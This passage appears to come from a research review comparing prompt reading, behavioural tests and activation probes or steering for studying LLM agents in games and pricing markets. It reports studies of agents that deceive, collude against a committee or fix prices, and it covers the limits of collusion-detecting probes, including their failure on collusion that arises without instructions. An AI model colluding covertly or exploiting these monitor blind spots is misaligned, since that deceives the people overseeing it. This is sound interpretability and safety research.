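Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that the agent's activations reveal an intention that its private reasoning does not. The gap is striking but calls for caution. The agent had meant to cooperate in only 25 of the 1,261 rounds. The researchers correctly point out that this imbalance does not bias AUROC, but it does make the estimate less certain. When they shuffled the labels as a check, the probe scored 0.39 instead of the expected 0.50.

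They also took the activations at the token where the agent declares its action. By then the model is choosing between "Cooperate" and "Defect", so its activations have to contain the choice. A perfect score there doesn't show that the agent had planned the betrayal earlier. Activations from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, would be a better test of earlier planning.

The score of 0.50 for private reasoning comes from a classifier that only counts words and pairs of words. A person or another language model might recognise a plan that this classifier misses. The researchers didn't change any activations to see whether the agents would keep their promises, and they leave such causal tests to future work.

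### Instruction or decision?

All the agents in that comparison had the same instruction to deceive, but many tests of probes don't hold the instructions constant. If every colluding agent is told to collude and no honest agent is, a probe can separate the two groups by detecting the instruction, without detecting anything about what the agents decided.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) reports an experiment designed to distinguish the two. Committees of three to eight agents, all copies of Qwen3 14B, discussed a choice between two options for four rounds and then voted. Some agents received a private brief to steer the committee towards the option the evidence did not support. Others received the same brief with a note saying that they had decided to refuse, and others received it with a sentence leaving the decision to them.

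The researchers trained one probe to separate colluders from everyone else, including the agents with the refusal note. They trained a second probe only on the agents with a free choice, to separate those who joined from those who refused. All of those agents had the same instructions, so the second probe could not succeed by detecting the brief. The AUROC scores were:

| Comparison | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
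|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full prompt | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same agents, without the brief | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choice: joiners and refusers | 0.86 | 0.98 |

For the middle row, Mohsin and Rahman removed the brief and the private messages, reran the model on the same public messages and recorded new activations. The first probe's score fell from 1.00 to 0.61, so the probe had relied mostly on the brief and the refusal note. With two other models and a second task, the scores without the brief were between 0.75 and 0.80. The second probe kept more of its accuracy, which suggests that the activations carry some information about the decision itself.

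The figures without the brief may be too low, because neither probe had been trained on inputs that lacked it. The second probe may also partly detect agreement with a partner rather than a decision to collude, since its worst mistakes were on honest agents that had coordinated in private.

Mohsin and Rahman also tested whether the first probe's direction affects behaviour. When they erased it from the colluders' activations, the share of successful collusion attempts fell from 41% to 26%. The share was 43% when they erased a random direction instead. Adding the probe's direction to agents that had refused to collude did not make them do so, even at strengths that garbled their text. The direction seems to contribute to collusion but not to be enough on its own to cause it.

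A researcher could easily make a similar mistake with pricing agents. A probe trained to separate sellers with Tian's evolved prompt from sellers without it would probably score close to 1.00, because the two groups are given different text. The researcher might then report a "coordination state" inside the model, when the result only confirms that the model received the prompt.

A better comparison would use only sellers with the evolved prompt, and separate periods when a seller followed its rival's price increase from periods when it did not. The probe would also have to do better than a simple formula fitted to the visible prices and profits. Otherwise it might detect only a large price increase by the rival.

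### Steering agents in games

Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, steered LLM agents with directions from a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to express each activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. Researchers usually name a feature after the words that activate it most strongly.

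Chojnacki gave each model a description of a prisoner's dilemma and the results of three rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, and Chojnacki measured the probability of defection in the fourth round for all 4³ = 64 possible histories. In Gemma 2B, the average was 55% without steering. Adding a feature for "sacrifice" lowered it to 22%, and subtracting the feature raised it to 69%. In Llama 3 8B, the average was about 70% without steering. Adding a feature for good and bad faith lowered it to 47%, and subtracting the feature raised it to 75%.

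Both features had more effect when added than when subtracted. According to Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found a similar asymmetry with an altruism vector in six games.

A feature for "trust" had almost no effect. The defection rate was 47% with it added and 50% with it subtracted, and the feature did not activate on the game's description. Most people would have expected trust to matter in this game, so a feature's label can mislead a reader much as a sentence in a prompt can. Chojnacki also tested 2,339 features in Gemma 2B alone. With so many, some would have large effects and fitting names by luck. The influential features also included one for "green", the word for the cooperative action.

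These experiments changed a single choice after a fixed history, with no live opponent to respond. They show that internal features can shift an agent's choices, but not what pattern of play two steered agents would settle into over many rounds.

#### The words on the buttons

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) studied both a model's internals and live play. In Llama 3 8B, they held the activations at a fixed value along one direction, at one layer and one token. As they raised the value from −30 to +30, the model's probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to 0.925, and its text stayed fluent. This is stronger causal evidence than the steering results of Sobotka and colleagues.

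What the direction represents is less clear. When the researchers repeated the search on three new sets of prompts, each gave a direction nearly perpendicular to the original. Holding the activations at +30 along the new direction left the probability of cooperation at 0.51 or less. The original direction works, but the researchers have no reliable method for finding it again.

They also compared the internal results with the effects of changing the prompt. Three larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, had cooperated in 89% to 100% of rounds. When the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" and kept the payoffs the same, cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. This drop, which can be measured without access to the weights, shows that the models had been responding largely to the words.

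One of the paper's internal measurements conflicts with the models' behaviour. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens to convert the activations at each layer into a provisional choice. At the final layer, the probability of cooperating was 0.393 for Llama 3 8B, 0.589 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.821 for Llama 3 70B. In the paper's own results, however, Llama 3 70B defected almost every time when it reasoned step by step, with a distance of 0.00 from mutual defection. The researchers still write that the order of the three probabilities matches how the models play in that condition.

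Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the larger models cooperated throughout live play when paired with each other. When paired with Llama 3 8B, which defects, they soon defected too. A measurement inside a larger model would have suggested a cooperative player, but whether it cooperated depended on its partner.

### Three ways to study the same agents

| | Reading the prompt | Experiments on behaviour | Measurements inside the model |
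|---|---|---|---|
| What can it predict? | The likely direction of a change in behaviour, but seldom its size | Actions in situations like those tested | A belief or choice, on inputs like those used to fit the probe |
| Does it show cause? | No | Yes, for whatever the researcher changed | Only if the researcher changes the activations |
| What does it miss? | Habits from training, and rules that the agents ignore | The steps between the text and the action | Anything the researcher did not think to look for |
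| Does it need open weights? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it describe one agent or the group? | The advice to each agent; the reader has to work out the interaction | Either | Usually one agent |

A reader of Tian's prompt would expect the ratchet rule to make a seller follow its rival's price increases. One could test this by deleting the rule or inserting its opposite, without access to the model's weights.

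Internal measurements would be more useful for explaining why sellers without an evolved prompt already charge high prices. These sellers may expect a price war if they undercut their rival, but Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4's written plans rarely mentioned one. A probe could test whether a seller represents its rival as likely to retaliate, and steering could test whether its price depends on that representation.

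Some evidence suggests that probes can find a disposition that no prompt mentions. In another experiment, Mohsin and Rahman trained colluding behaviour into some agents' weights and gave every agent the same honest instructions. The probe trained on instructed colluders separated these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995, and the probe trained on free choices reached 0.928. A word-based classifier reached only 0.807 on the agents' public messages. The researchers note that the probes may instead have detected another trace of the training, such as the style of the replies the agents learned from.

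Collusion that emerges without instructions may look different inside the model from instructed collusion. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) found that probes fitted to instructed collusion worked only partly on uninstructed collusion. On one set of uninstructed cases, Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50, no better than chance, while a simple word count of the agents' open discussion scored 0.89. This matters for Tian's sellers, because nobody told them to collude.

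#### From one agent to the group

Rose and colleagues combine the probe scores of several agents into one score for the group, because the signs of collusion may be spread over an unknown subset of its members. No way of combining the scores was best on every task. The group score can indicate that some agents are colluding, but it does not explain how their choices fit together. Measures of group behaviour such as Riedl's do not explain this either.

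In a market, part of the mechanism lies outside both models. One seller's price enters the shared history, changes the other seller's activations in the next period, and so affects the price that seller sets in response. A complete account would have to follow this loop through both sellers.

This would be easier to try in the grid world, because its agents run on GPT-OSS-120B, which has public weights. Kumar, Saito and colleagues attribute their agents' success to predictability. If they are right, an agent's activations should contain a prediction of its teammate's next move, and a probe trained on those activations should predict the move more accurately than a formula that uses only the visible tiles. Steering an agent to expect a teammate on a particular tile should also make it choose a different tile, as the constitution's fourth rule requires.

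### Marr's levels

It may seem that an explanation in terms of activations competes with one in terms of written rules. Whether it does depends on what each is supposed to explain. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to study a system that processes information, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply them to language models. For a pricing agent, they might look like this:

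- *Computational level:* what the system does and why. The seller keeps its price high because this earns more over the whole run.
- *Algorithmic level:* the representations and steps it uses. The seller compares its rival's last two prices and raises its own by the same percentage.
- *Implementation level:* what physically carries out those steps. In a language model, this means particular weights and activations.

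Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that prompting and research on internal mechanisms are complementary, like behavioural psychology and cognitive neuroscience, because they explain a model at different levels. They see prompting as strongest at the computational level. For instance, researchers have found that models can use ciphers that shift each letter by 1, 3 or 13 places, which are common on the internet, but do much worse with other shifts. This suggests that the models learned those particular shifts from internet text. They see internal analysis as strongest at the implementation level. Researchers used it to find that a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, had learned to add numbers by rotating around a circle.

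The opposing view is that an account based on the prompt and one based on measurements inside the model can contradict each other at the algorithmic level, where Holtzman and Tan agree that the two approaches meet. Suppose a seller's evolved prompt includes a rule to follow its rival's price increases, but experiments on the seller's activations show that the rival's price has no effect and the seller just repeats its own last price. The claim that the seller follows the rule would be false even if the two accounts were assigned to different levels, because following the rule requires the rival's price to affect the seller's choice.

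The second view is right about inferring a coordination mechanism from a prompt. Someone who does this is claiming that the agents carry out particular steps, and measurements of those steps could prove the claim wrong. The claim is the reader's, because the prompt is just part of the input. Holtzman and Tan similarly distinguish prompt engineering, which looks for a text that works, from prompt science, which varies the text to test a hypothesis. An evolved prompt comes from automated prompt engineering, and its rules become hypotheses about the agents only when a reader proposes them as such.

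When accounts disagree, the internal one should not always be preferred. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes existing mechanistic explanations as partial and limited to processes simpler than a model's high-level abilities. Holtzman and Tan add that the only completely faithful explanation of an output would be the entire computation behind it, which nobody could use. Llama 3 70B defected despite its high internal reading for cooperation, which shows why a partial account needs to be checked against behaviour.
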